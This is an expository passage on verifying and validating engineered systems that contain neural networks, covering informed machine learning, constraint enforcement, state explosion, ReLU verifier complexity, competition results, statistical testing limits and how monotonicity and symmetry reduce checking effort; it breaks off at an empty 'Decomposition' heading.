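# Verifying and validating engineered systems that contain AI, and whether explicit knowledge makes it easier

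## The hypothesis and what it would take to test it

Verification and validation are the two kinds of checks engineers do before they trust a system with real work. *Engineered System* in SEBoK, the systems engineering profession's reference guide, defines an engineered system as one that people design to serve a purpose in an anticipated environment while complying with constraints. Examples include aircraft, power grids and road vehicles. A growing number of these systems contain a neural network or similar model that engineers fitted to data rather than programmed line by line. Checking methods developed for ordinary software work poorly on such components. One proposed remedy is to build them with knowledge that people have already written down, such as equations, logical rules, simulations and known symmetries, in the hope of making them easier to check.

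### A learned controller for a power grid

Grid operators must continually decide how much each generator should produce. The calculation behind that decision, AC optimal power flow, searches for the cheapest operating point at which supply matches demand and no equipment exceeds its limits. The search is slow because the equations of alternating current are nonlinear and can have solutions that are only locally best. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks to imitate the solver. One of their networks takes in the demand at every load on the grid and outputs each generator's active power (the part that does useful work) and voltage. If an operator connected that network directly to the generators, it would be a learned controller, and someone would have to check it.

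Checking needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the grid, most of it already exists as engineering limits. Each generator's output must stay between a minimum and a maximum, the voltage at each bus (a junction of the grid) must stay within a band, and the current on each line must stay below a ceiling. Write X for the set of demand patterns the controller may face, F for the set of operating points that respect every limit, and f for the trained network. The requirement is then

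f(x) ∈ F for every x in X.

The statement is difficult to verify because it covers every demand pattern in X. Demand varies continuously, so X contains infinitely many patterns, and a test campaign samples only some of them. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the statement holds for all of X. If the statement is false or the proof fails, engineers can settle for a worst-case guarantee, which is a proven limit on how large the violation can be. For example, they might prove that no demand pattern in X overloads any line by more than 3 percent.

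Verification in the broad sense covers any objective evidence that the controller meets its stated requirements. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties it to each "shall" statement in the requirements and allows proof by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation uses the same four means to check whether the product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. As IEEE's *System Validation* points out, a system can pass every verification check and still fail validation if the requirements were wrong or incomplete. Suppose the engineers drew X from ten years of demand records, and then a cluster of large factories connects to the grid, or a storm takes out a line and changes the equations that link voltages to currents. The proof over X is still correct, but only for the grid as it was before the change.

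### The conjecture of 2022

In *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security*, Myne, Leahy and Soklaski (2022) surveyed ways of combining data with scientific and expert knowledge for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre. Among the research gaps they listed was the verification and validation of engineered systems, which they called "an exponential problem in general" (the cases to check multiply as a system grows) and said AI makes more so. They considered it plausible that "explicitly informed techniques are easier to verify/validate". The implied comparison is with purely learned models, which are fit to data without explicit domain knowledge. They asked for proof of the hypothesis and for specific methods of testing informed systems.

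The entry is a few lines long, and no theorem, experiment or definition of "easier" supports it. Elsewhere, Myne and colleagues guessed at a mechanism, which is that standard verification methods might work better on models with fewer neurons. But they listed this among the benefits they had expected and not found to be prevalent in the literature. Few papers measured how knowledge affects network size, and in those the network sometimes shrank and sometimes grew. The figures that Myne and colleagues could collect were about learning, such as savings of 40 to 96 percent in training data. They had much less evidence about safety. They marked "correct-by-construction" as a gain that authors only implied, and interpretability as one that authors claimed without measuring it.

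An earlier survey, *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), shows why the evidence was so thin. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues sorted the literature by motive in this survey, which also supplied much of Myne and colleagues' taxonomy. They found four motives: training with less data, better test performance, interpretability, and conformity with existing knowledge, but not making systems easier to check. Conformity comes closest, though a model can agree with known physics on every test case and still be as hard to prove safe as any other.

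Myne and colleagues also wrote that the performance losses knowledge can cause are largely unreported. A constraint can be too tight, mislead the learner, or slow down training, for example. In two of the cases they reviewed, adding knowledge increased the amount of computation needed. Researchers reported gains more often than disadvantages, and sometimes used a questionable baseline or none. The published successes therefore probably overstate the benefits of informed models somewhat.

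### Where knowledge enters a model

Von Rueden and colleagues define informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge. The knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation, and enter the development process explicitly. They distinguish four points at which it can enter.

Engineers can add knowledge through the training data by running a simulator and combining its output with their recorded data. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, simulate street scenes in particular weather and light.

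Explicit knowledge can enter through the structure of the model, which von Rueden and colleagues call the hypothesis set. Giraud and colleagues built a second grid network this way. It predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed circuit equations then convert those voltages into line currents and power flows. Training can change the predicted voltages but not the equations.

Explicit knowledge can also enter through the learning algorithm, usually as a penalty. Water in a lake does not get lighter with depth, so training can penalize a model of lake temperature whenever its predictions imply lighter water below heavier water.

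Finally, engineers can check the finished model's predictions against what they know, and discard or flag the ones that conflict with it. For the grid controller, a small program could compare every proposed setpoint with the generator's limits before the controller applies it.

The line between informed and purely learned models is less clear than the four entry points suggest. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, has a built-in assumption that an object remains the same object when it shifts across the picture. Von Rueden and colleagues cite it as an example of knowledge in a model's structure, and Myne and colleagues count it as a precursor of informed AI. Yet many engineers would choose this network as their "purely learned" baseline. Anyone testing the hypothesis therefore has to state which knowledge they are adding, and to what model.

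### Soft and hard constraints

For checking, the entry point matters less than whether the finished model can still break the rule. A soft constraint is a penalty during training. In the general form that von Rueden and colleagues give, the learner minimises a weighted sum:

λ₁ · (error against the labelled data) + λ₂ · (penalty on complexity) + λ₃ · (violation of the known equations).

The third term depends only on the inputs and the model's own answers, so developers can compute it for cases without a known correct answer. In the grid networks, the violation term is the square of the overshoot. If a generator may produce at most 100 megawatts and the network outputs 103, the penalty is 9 before weighting. The penalty is zero for any output within the limits.

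Such a penalty leaves the model free to break the rule, for two reasons. The learner can trade a small violation against a better fit to the data, at a rate that the weights set. And training evaluates the penalty only on a finite sample of inputs, while the requirement covers all of X. Von Rueden and colleagues write that putting a differential equation into the training objective "ensures" physically plausible output, which is too strong. Giraud and colleagues state plainly that penalties encourage feasible setpoints and guarantee nothing. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, draw the same line between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. (Neurosymbolic systems join neural networks to symbolic rules or logical reasoning.)

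A hard constraint removes the network's freedom to break a rule. The simplest kind for the grid is an output stage that caps each generator's setpoint at its rated maximum, whatever the network outputs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of assurances, from networks that developers train without any requirements and must check from outside, to networks whose architecture itself satisfies the requirement. Soft and hard constraints during learning lie between these extremes, as do "shield" layers, which assign zero probability to any output that could break a rule.

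A hard constraint guarantees only the property it encodes. With the cap on generators in place, for example, a line could still overload. Marra and colleagues stress that even the guarantee a shield does provide depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. A capped controller that reads a faulty demand sensor will issue setpoints that obey the cap but don't match actual demand.

Enforcing a hard constraint can make other properties harder to prove. The first grid network passes its setpoints to a conventional power flow solver, which calculates the rest of the grid's state. When the solver converges, supply and demand balance exactly, so the power balance is a hard constraint. Bound propagation, a common verification technique, pushes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer to obtain a guaranteed range of outputs. It cannot continue through the solver, which works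 by repeated approximation and has no closed formula. Using the solver to enforce the power balance therefore prevents bound propagation from proving that the voltage and line limits hold.

### Five meanings of "easier"

Myne and colleagues did not define "easier to verify/validate". Engineers could mean at least five things by it:

1. A formal proof of the same property takes less computing time.
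2. The worst-case guarantee is tighter: the proven ceiling on violations is lower.
3. Testers need fewer test cases to reach the same confidence.
4. Human reviewers find more of the faults, because they can read part of the model.
5. A certifier, such as an aviation authority, accepts the resulting evidence.

An informed model can help in the first sense and hurt in the second. In the second grid network, the one that predicts voltages, each limit depends on only a few outputs, which makes each proof smaller. To check the line between two buses, for example, a verifier needs only four numbers, the real and imaginary parts of two voltages. But the network has to predict the state of the whole grid, and Giraud and colleagues warn that the larger number of outputs loosens the bounds and complicates verification after training.

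The second meaning also mixes two effects. Suppose the true worst overload is 4 percent, but the verifier, which has to overestimate to be safe, can prove only that it stays below 10 percent. An informed model might bring the proven figure down to 6 percent because its true worst case is lower or because the verifier overestimates less. Strictly speaking, only the smaller overestimate makes the model easier to check. A lower true worst case makes it a better model, which is a separate claim.

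The fourth meaning depends on people, because explicit rules help a reviewer only if the reviewer understands them correctly. Lincoln Laboratory researchers later tested this on human subjects. The fifth depends on institutions, whose standards may not provide a way to accept a proof about a neural network, even if the proof was easy to obtain.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Testing the hypothesis requires an informed model and a purely learned one that do the same task over the same operating domain. They should also be about equally accurate, because useless models can be very easy to verify. A controller that ignores demand and always requests the same mid-range output will satisfy every generator limit, and the proof takes one line. Marra and colleagues describe a learned version of this failure, in which a network is given three images of handwritten digits and trained only on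 the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule completely by classifying every image as a zero.

Both models must be tested for the same property, measured in the same way, because small differences in measurement can change the result. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent between total generation and total load, but they point out that a system-wide average lets a surplus at one bus cancel a shortage at another, so they also report the error at each bus. An informed model could meet the system-wide limit and still have large errors at individual buses. The comparison should focus on properties that developers built into neither model, since an informed model satisfies its built-in rule by construction.

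The verifier and its time budget should also be the same, because verification tools differ so much in speed and precision that changing the tool can outweigh any effect of the knowledge. An informed network with a third of the parameters may be easier to verify because it is smaller, so it should be compared with a purely learned network of the same size. If that network is as accurate and can be verified as quickly, the improvement is due to size rather than knowledge.

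The test must also count the effort of checking the knowledge itself, which is the condition experimenters are most likely to skip. Someone has to establish that the equation or rule is true across the operating domain, that the code implements it, and that its symbols mean what the person who wrote the rule thinks they mean. Marra and colleagues retell a driving example in which the symbols go wrong. A system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and it learns to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision. Its decisions still satisfy every rule, but the mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights. A purely learned model has no symbols to misread in this way, so a comparison should count the effort of ruling out such errors against the informed model. It should also count the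 computation needed for the symbolic part, which can grow exponentially in probabilistic systems.

### Who expects it to hold, and who doubts it

Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, see great potential for neurosymbolic designs to make verification and validation easier, though they found that existing methods do not apply to some of those designs by default. Chiatti and colleagues go further and expect symbolic approaches to remain essential for assurance, because they regard the limits of purely neural systems as inherent. Marra and colleagues write that symbolic structure can sometimes make certification tractable, but that wrong or overly strict constraints can degrade a model, and that a model that provably meets its specification may still not do what its user wanted. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic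 Robustness Verification* (2025) gives a more technical reason for doubt, reporting that the verification of such hybrids remains largely unexplored and that solver-based methods scale exponentially worse than the approximate method it proposes.

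## Why the number of cases to check grows exponentially

The exponential growth that Myne and colleagues had in mind starts with simply counting the cases. Memory makes the growth worse, and a learned component rules out some of the shortcuts engineers use to limit it.

### Combinations of settings

Take a delivery drone with twenty on/off options, such as a backup radio or a heated sensor, and ten inputs, such as wind speed and battery charge. Testers round each input to ten levels. The options allow 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and the inputs allow 10¹⁰. Together they give

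2²⁰ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶ cases.

A test rig that runs a million cases a second would take about 330 years to check every case. A rig ten times as fast would take 33 years, but adding one more input with ten levels would bring the time back to 330 years. Each part that designers add multiplies the number of cases.

Many of these cases are redundant. If the heated sensor has no influence on the radio, nobody needs to test every combination of the two. Combinatorial testing therefore covers every pair or triple of settings instead of every full combination. But leaving cases out is safe only if the parts don't interact, and engineers have to know that from the design, because they can't learn it from tests they skipped.

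### Memory and sequences of inputs

The figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that the drone's response depends only on its current settings. Sifakis (2023) points out in *Testing System Intelligence* that exhaustive testing from the outside is possible only for memoryless functions with a finite set of inputs, such as simple logic circuits. A system with memory can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before, so testers have to try sequences of inputs. With k possible inputs at each step, there are kᵀ sequences of T steps. A device with only 16 possible inputs has about 10¹² sequences of ten steps, which the rig could run in 13 days if each sequence took no longer than a single case. The 10²⁴ or so sequences of twenty steps would take 38 billion years.

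Model checking avoids listing the sequences by exploring every state that a model of the system can reach and checking the requirement in each one. Two sequences that lead to the same state have the same possible futures, so the model checker needs to explore that state only once. A finite search can therefore cover sequences of unlimited length.

The number of states then becomes the difficulty. A system with b bits of memory has up to 2ᵇ states, so three 32-bit numbers allow about 8 × 10²⁸. When components run side by side, their state counts multiply, so ten components with 100 states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states. Engineers call this state explosion. Model checkers reduce it by representing large sets of states as a single formula and by merging states that differ only in irrelevant details. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) notes that these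 methods work well enough for chip designers to use them routinely.

Even a network with no memory becomes part of a system with memory when it controls a machine. A drone's position, for example, depends on every earlier command, so a steering error too small to matter at one step can build up over a thousand steps. A proof about the network's output for each input separately doesn't rule out this buildup.

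### What a learned component adds

In conventional software, a programmer specifies which cases the program treats differently. If a line of code makes the drone land when its battery falls below 15 percent, a tester can read that line and choose one case on each side of the threshold. A trained network's behaviour depends instead on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a tester can't tell from reading them which inputs the network treats alike.

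Engineers also tend to use networks for problems with many inputs. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images of that size.

The environment also becomes harder to describe. Conventional verification usually lets the environment do anything within loose constraints, so the model includes more behaviour than can really occur. Seshia and colleagues argue that this approach fails for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, because engineers may be unable even to list all the relevant variables, and a loose model of the other road users would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

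A common type of network does have branches, although no programmer wrote them. It consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. For a unit in the first layer with two inputs, the boundary z = 0 is a straight line that cuts the plane of possible inputs in half. On one side the output is zero, and on the other it equals z. Units in later layers cut the plane along lines that bend wherever they cross an earlier unit's boundary. Within any region where every unit stays on or stays off, the whole network is a linear function, and linear functions are easy to check.

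Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs. It has one input x, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which always equals x. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 2 when x lies between −1 and 2. A solver can look for a violation in each of the four on/off patterns:

- First unit on, second off: x is positive and y = x, so y is at most 2.
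- First unit off, second on: x is negative and y = x, so y is below 0.
- Both off: x must be 0, so y = 0.
- Both on: x would have to be positive and negative at once, so no input produces this pattern.

None of the four contains a violation, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. Each case is a linear program, a problem of satisfying several linear inequalities at once, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of cases, because n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 units. At a million linear programs a second, checking them all would take more than 36,000 years.

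### How many patterns occur

Most of the 2⁶⁰ patterns may correspond to no input at all, like the "both on" pattern above. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, start from a classical formula for networks with one hidden layer. If m units cut an input space of n dimensions, and their boundaries lie in general position (no unusual coincidences), the number of regions is

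C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. For 60 units and two inputs, this gives 1,831 regions. For five inputs it gives about 6 million, still tiny compared with 2⁶⁰.

In deeper networks the boundaries can bend, so the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. But Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the average number over networks with random weights grows only as a power of the number of units, regardless of depth. They also trained several networks to recognise handwritten digits, including one with three layers of 20 units, and counted the regions in planes through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of units, which is 1,800 for 60 units. It dipped slightly during training and recovered, but never grew exponentially.

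This offers limited reassurance for images, because the digit pictures have 784 pixels and the slices had only two dimensions. When a network has at least as many inputs as units, the bound that Hanin and Rolnick proved for the full space is 2ⁿ again. Their theorem also assumes that the weights stay within certain limits, which they checked by experiment for trained networks but did not prove. The result therefore helps most for controllers with few inputs. For a network with 300 units and five inputs, they estimate about 20 billion regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns.

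### How solvers branch

Twenty billion linear programs are still too many, so solvers try to avoid checking each region separately. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, starts with an assignment of values that may violate some of the ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs are not enough. In their experiments, Reluplex could ignore many of the units.

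The best current tools combine bound propagation with branching. They start from the permitted range of inputs and calculate a range for each unit's weighted sum z. If that range lies entirely above or below zero, the unit is stable and needs no split. For an unstable unit, the tool replaces the kinked ReLU function with straight lines that enclose it, which keeps the calculation fast but makes the bounds looser. If the bounds on the output still satisfy the requirement, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool picks an unstable unit, splits it into two cases and recalculates the bounds for each. When the bounds prove the requirement for a case, the tool does not need to check the patterns within that case separately, and there may be billions of them.

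The number of unstable units therefore matters more than the total number, and it depends partly on how developers write the network down. Two networks that give identical answers to every input can differ in how hard they are to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 120 test problems that mixes original networks with versions rewritten by Relusplitter, a program that makes stable units unstable without changing the network's function. The competition's top two tools solved all 120 problems, but the tool that came third overall solved only 78 percent of them.

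### What the complexity results prove

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and a computer can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

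The proof turns logical formulas into networks. In the well-known problem 3SAT, one has to find true/false values that satisfy a long list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, one can express "not x" as 1 − x and a three-part "or" as

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

If at least one of the three values is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the expression equals 1. If all three are 0, the expression equals 0. The network then adds up the values for all k clauses, and the sum can reach k exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

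Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in this proof and sharpened the result. The original argument for membership in NP relied on guessing an input, without limiting how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange guessed the on/off pattern instead, because a linear program can settle the rest once the pattern is known. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. In an expanded version of the paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they explain that it stays hard even if such a network has only one output, or if a network's weights and constants take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). If the number of ReLUs has a fixed maximum, a solver can verify the network in polynomial time however large the rest of it is, but the time still roughly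 doubles with each ReLU added to that maximum.

These theorems are about the worst case. They don't imply that a given trained network is hard to verify, or that verification time must grow exponentially for the networks engineers build, so NP-completeness alone is a poor reason to give up on verifying a particular controller. For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the designer converted random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, much as the proof does. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four tools solved all 100 problems. Random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary logic solvers, so these results don't contradict the theorems.

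### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The yearly competition is the best record of what is feasible in practice, because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and the same time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight entries and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 ranked tools and 24 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

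The table gives a selection of the 2026 results. "Solved" means that the tool either proved the requirement or found a valid counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Requirement | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advisories over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions over the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
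| Power grid setpoints | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Limit violations within a tolerance, near a known demand pattern | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | Same label after small changes to selected pixels or to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to the image | 123 of 200 |
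| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same label after small changes to the image | 36 of 45 |

Verification tools have improved quickly on the collision avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 of these networks in 2017, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools could manage only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. One property they checked was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, with a time limit of just under two minutes per problem.

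Sifakis wrote in 2023 that only black-box testing, which looks at inputs and outputs alone, could be applied to neural networks. That is clearly too pessimistic for networks like these.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters was easier for α,β-CROWN than the transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers contain more complicated nonlinear operations than ReLUs, and those are harder to enclose tightly with straight lines. For the traffic sign classifiers, the tools solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved none of the networks robust.

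The coverage of the proofs matters more than their number. The image results are local, meaning that each one covers a single picture and slight changes to it. In one set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Eighteen such local proofs about a classifier leave almost all of its possible inputs unchecked. The safety certificates cover the whole state space, but only for systems with at most six dimensions.

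The power grid networks fall in between. They do the same job as the controller in the previous section and must meet the same kinds of requirements, but each problem covers only a small neighbourhood around a demand pattern known to have a feasible solution. Solving 68 of the 69 problems is therefore far from proving f(x) ∈ F for every demand pattern in X.

The percentages also reflect how the designers chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 set, they removed cases that a basic method could already prove, which makes the tools look worse. For the transformers, they made the networks shallow and narrow to give the tools a chance of succeeding. A more representative figure comes from the preparation of another set, which used six image classifiers that developers had trained to be provable. The winning tool ran out of time on 5 percent of 60,000 robustness checks, with 1,000 seconds allowed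 for each. On the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14 percent.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of the errors came from a single unfinished tool with a bug in its output, but the winner also had an error. On the transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of this problem set had filtered out nearly every case with a known counterexample, so false proofs would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal for tools to supply proofs that others can check.

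### How much failure-free testing can show

Where proof is infeasible, engineers can test a random sample of cases. This avoids the exponential growth because the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible cases. The size of the sample needed depends on how rare failures must be.

Suppose a system fails on each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

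(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can claim that the failure probability is below about one in a thousand. Civil aviation commonly requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by the same formula takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A thousand aircraft would still need more than three centuries. If a single failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fix the fault, the system has changed, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

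*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines alternatives to testing the complete system directly. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, but the paper found that this also needs far too much testing at such low failure rates. Another is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10⁵ hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But independence is an assumption, and testing it at that level takes as much effort as testing the combined system directly. Experiments with separately written programs had also found that they fail together more often than independence predicts, because different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

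Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs. If an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run perfectly for a year therefore has an even chance of surviving one more year and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving ten more. An assessor who expects much higher reliability after a short trial must be relying mostly on reasons they had before it. Those reasons may be good, such as a proof or a simple design, but they need to be checked separately.

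The targets for road vehicles are less extreme but still hard to reach. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Since even a very safe fleet will have some fatal crashes, a more realistic aim is to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. That requires enough driving to expect roughly 96 deaths, which is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

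More common events are much easier to measure. Reported crashes occur about 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that a fleet crashes no more often. Road testing can therefore provide substantial evidence about minor crashes long before it provides firm evidence about deaths. Developers can gather miles faster in accelerated simulation, but the evidence then depends on how faithful the simulator is.

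All of these figures are valid only if the tests resemble real use and someone notices every failure. For example, a million miles of driving on dry motorways is weak evidence about how a car will perform on icy streets.

### Perception without a specification

Every method described so far needs a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. For the grid controller, engineering limits provide it. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a car module that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody can write down, as a condition on pixels, which images contain a pedestrian, which is largely why a network is trained to do the task. Testers can ask people to label individual images, but a proof needs a specification that covers all images.

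Verifiers therefore usually prove instead that a classifier gives the same label to a human-labelled image and to every image very close to it. This property is precise, but a classifier can satisfy it around a photograph of a pedestrian and still miss the same pedestrian in a different coat. A classifier can also satisfy it by consistently giving the wrong label.

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle instead. A rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state and doesn't mention pixels. The difficulty moves to modeling the environment, because proving that the vehicle follows the rule now requires describing which camera images a given street scene can produce.

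Some problems in the 2026 competition attempt this with a second neural network that generates the images. In one of them, the generator produces views from a taxiing aircraft. It takes two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two more for variations in the surroundings, and feeds the resulting image to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. The requirement was modest, since the steering output only had to stay close to a simpler approximation of it. More importantly, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If it never learned to generate a wet runway at dusk, the proof doesn't cover that case, and no verifier will detect the omission. Validation has to establish whether the generator resembles the real world.

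### Systems that keep learning

The proofs and test records above apply to a network with fixed weights. Some systems continue to learn after deployment, and many others receive regular updates. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either allow for future changes in the learner or be repeated as the system changes. Repeating a proof is realistic for a collision avoidance network that a tool can check in minutes, but much less so for a network whose first proof barely finished.

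Frequent retraining weakens statistical evidence more. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive eight hours a day and receive a retrained network every week. Each version accumulates 560,000 hours of driving before the next replaces it. Even a week without failures supports an upper bound of only about 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. A year without failures on the same network would lower the bound to about 10⁻⁷. Developers can argue that most of the evidence carries over because each update is small. In conventional software, they might support this by showing which lines of code changed and which functions depend on them. But retraining can shift every weight in a network, so a small change in average behaviour may hide a large change on a few rare inputs.

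## What theory says about knowledge and the cost of checking

Explicit knowledge can greatly reduce the number of cases to check, but usually only if it gives the finished model an exact property. For example, suppose a small network controls the cooling fan of a drone's battery. It sets the fan's power from the temperatures of ten cells, each rounded to one of ten levels, so it has 10¹⁰ possible inputs. Engineers have to show that the fan never draws more than 50 watts, and that it draws at least 20 watts whenever any cell reaches 50 °C.

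### Monotonicity

A hotter cell should never lead to less cooling. If developers build this rule into the network, its output can never fall when an input rises, a property called monotonicity. The fan then draws the most power when all ten cells are at their hottest level. A single evaluation at that point shows whether the network meets the 50-watt limit for all 10¹⁰ inputs and for every temperature between the levels. Checking the 20-watt requirement takes ten evaluations, each with one cell at 50 °C and the other nine at their coldest level.

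The rule saves fewer evaluations if it covers only some of the inputs. With seven monotonic inputs, testers still have to try every combination of the other three, which takes 1,000 evaluations. The rule also helps only if the requirement is a limit on the output. If the fan's power had to stay within 2 watts of an ideal value that rises with temperature, the gap between the actual and ideal power could grow and shrink many times, and engineers couldn't tell in advance which input would make it largest.

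Developers can guarantee monotonicity by forbidding negative weights, so that no unit's output falls when one of its inputs rises. But a ReLU network with this restriction can't learn a curve that levels off as the input rises, such as a fan's power near its maximum.

A training penalty doesn't guarantee monotonicity, so engineers have to prove it afterwards. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as a search for a counterexample, in which some inputs rise, none fall, and the output drops. The search is a non-convex optimisation problem, so a solver can get stuck at solutions that are only locally best. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) instead checks the sign of each coefficient in every region of the domain where the network is linear. If the signs agree everywhere, the network is monotonic. Otherwise, the method shows where monotonicity fails.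 The number of regions limits this approach, but engineers need the proof only once and can then check any number of upper limits with one evaluation each.

### Symmetry

If the ten cells are identical and their positions don't matter, swapping two temperatures should leave the fan's power unchanged. Testers then need to know only how many cells are at each level, not which ones. The number of distinct cases is

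C(10 + 10 − 1, 10) = C(19, 10) = 92,378,

about 108,000 times fewer than 10¹⁰. For twenty cells, the count falls from 10²⁰ to about 10 million. With a fixed number of levels, it grows as a power of the number of cells instead of exponentially. Symmetry also combines well with monotonicity: the 20-watt requirement now takes one evaluation instead of ten.

Sorting the temperatures before they enter the network is a simple way to build in this symmetry. The network then gives the same answer for every ordering, however developers trained it. Training on shuffled copies of the data only encourages symmetry, so to use the smaller count, engineers would have to prove that swapping each of the nine neighbouring pairs of inputs never changes the output. Nine proofs are enough because any reordering is a series of such swaps.

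The cells must also be interchangeable in reality. If five of them sit next to a hot motor, testers can exchange cells only within each group of five, which leaves 2,002², or about 4 million, cases. Engineers who overlooked the motor could still prove that the symmetric network meets every stated requirement. But the network would respond the same way to a hot cell beside the motor and a hot cell in the airflow, and only validation would reveal the mistake.

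### Decomposition

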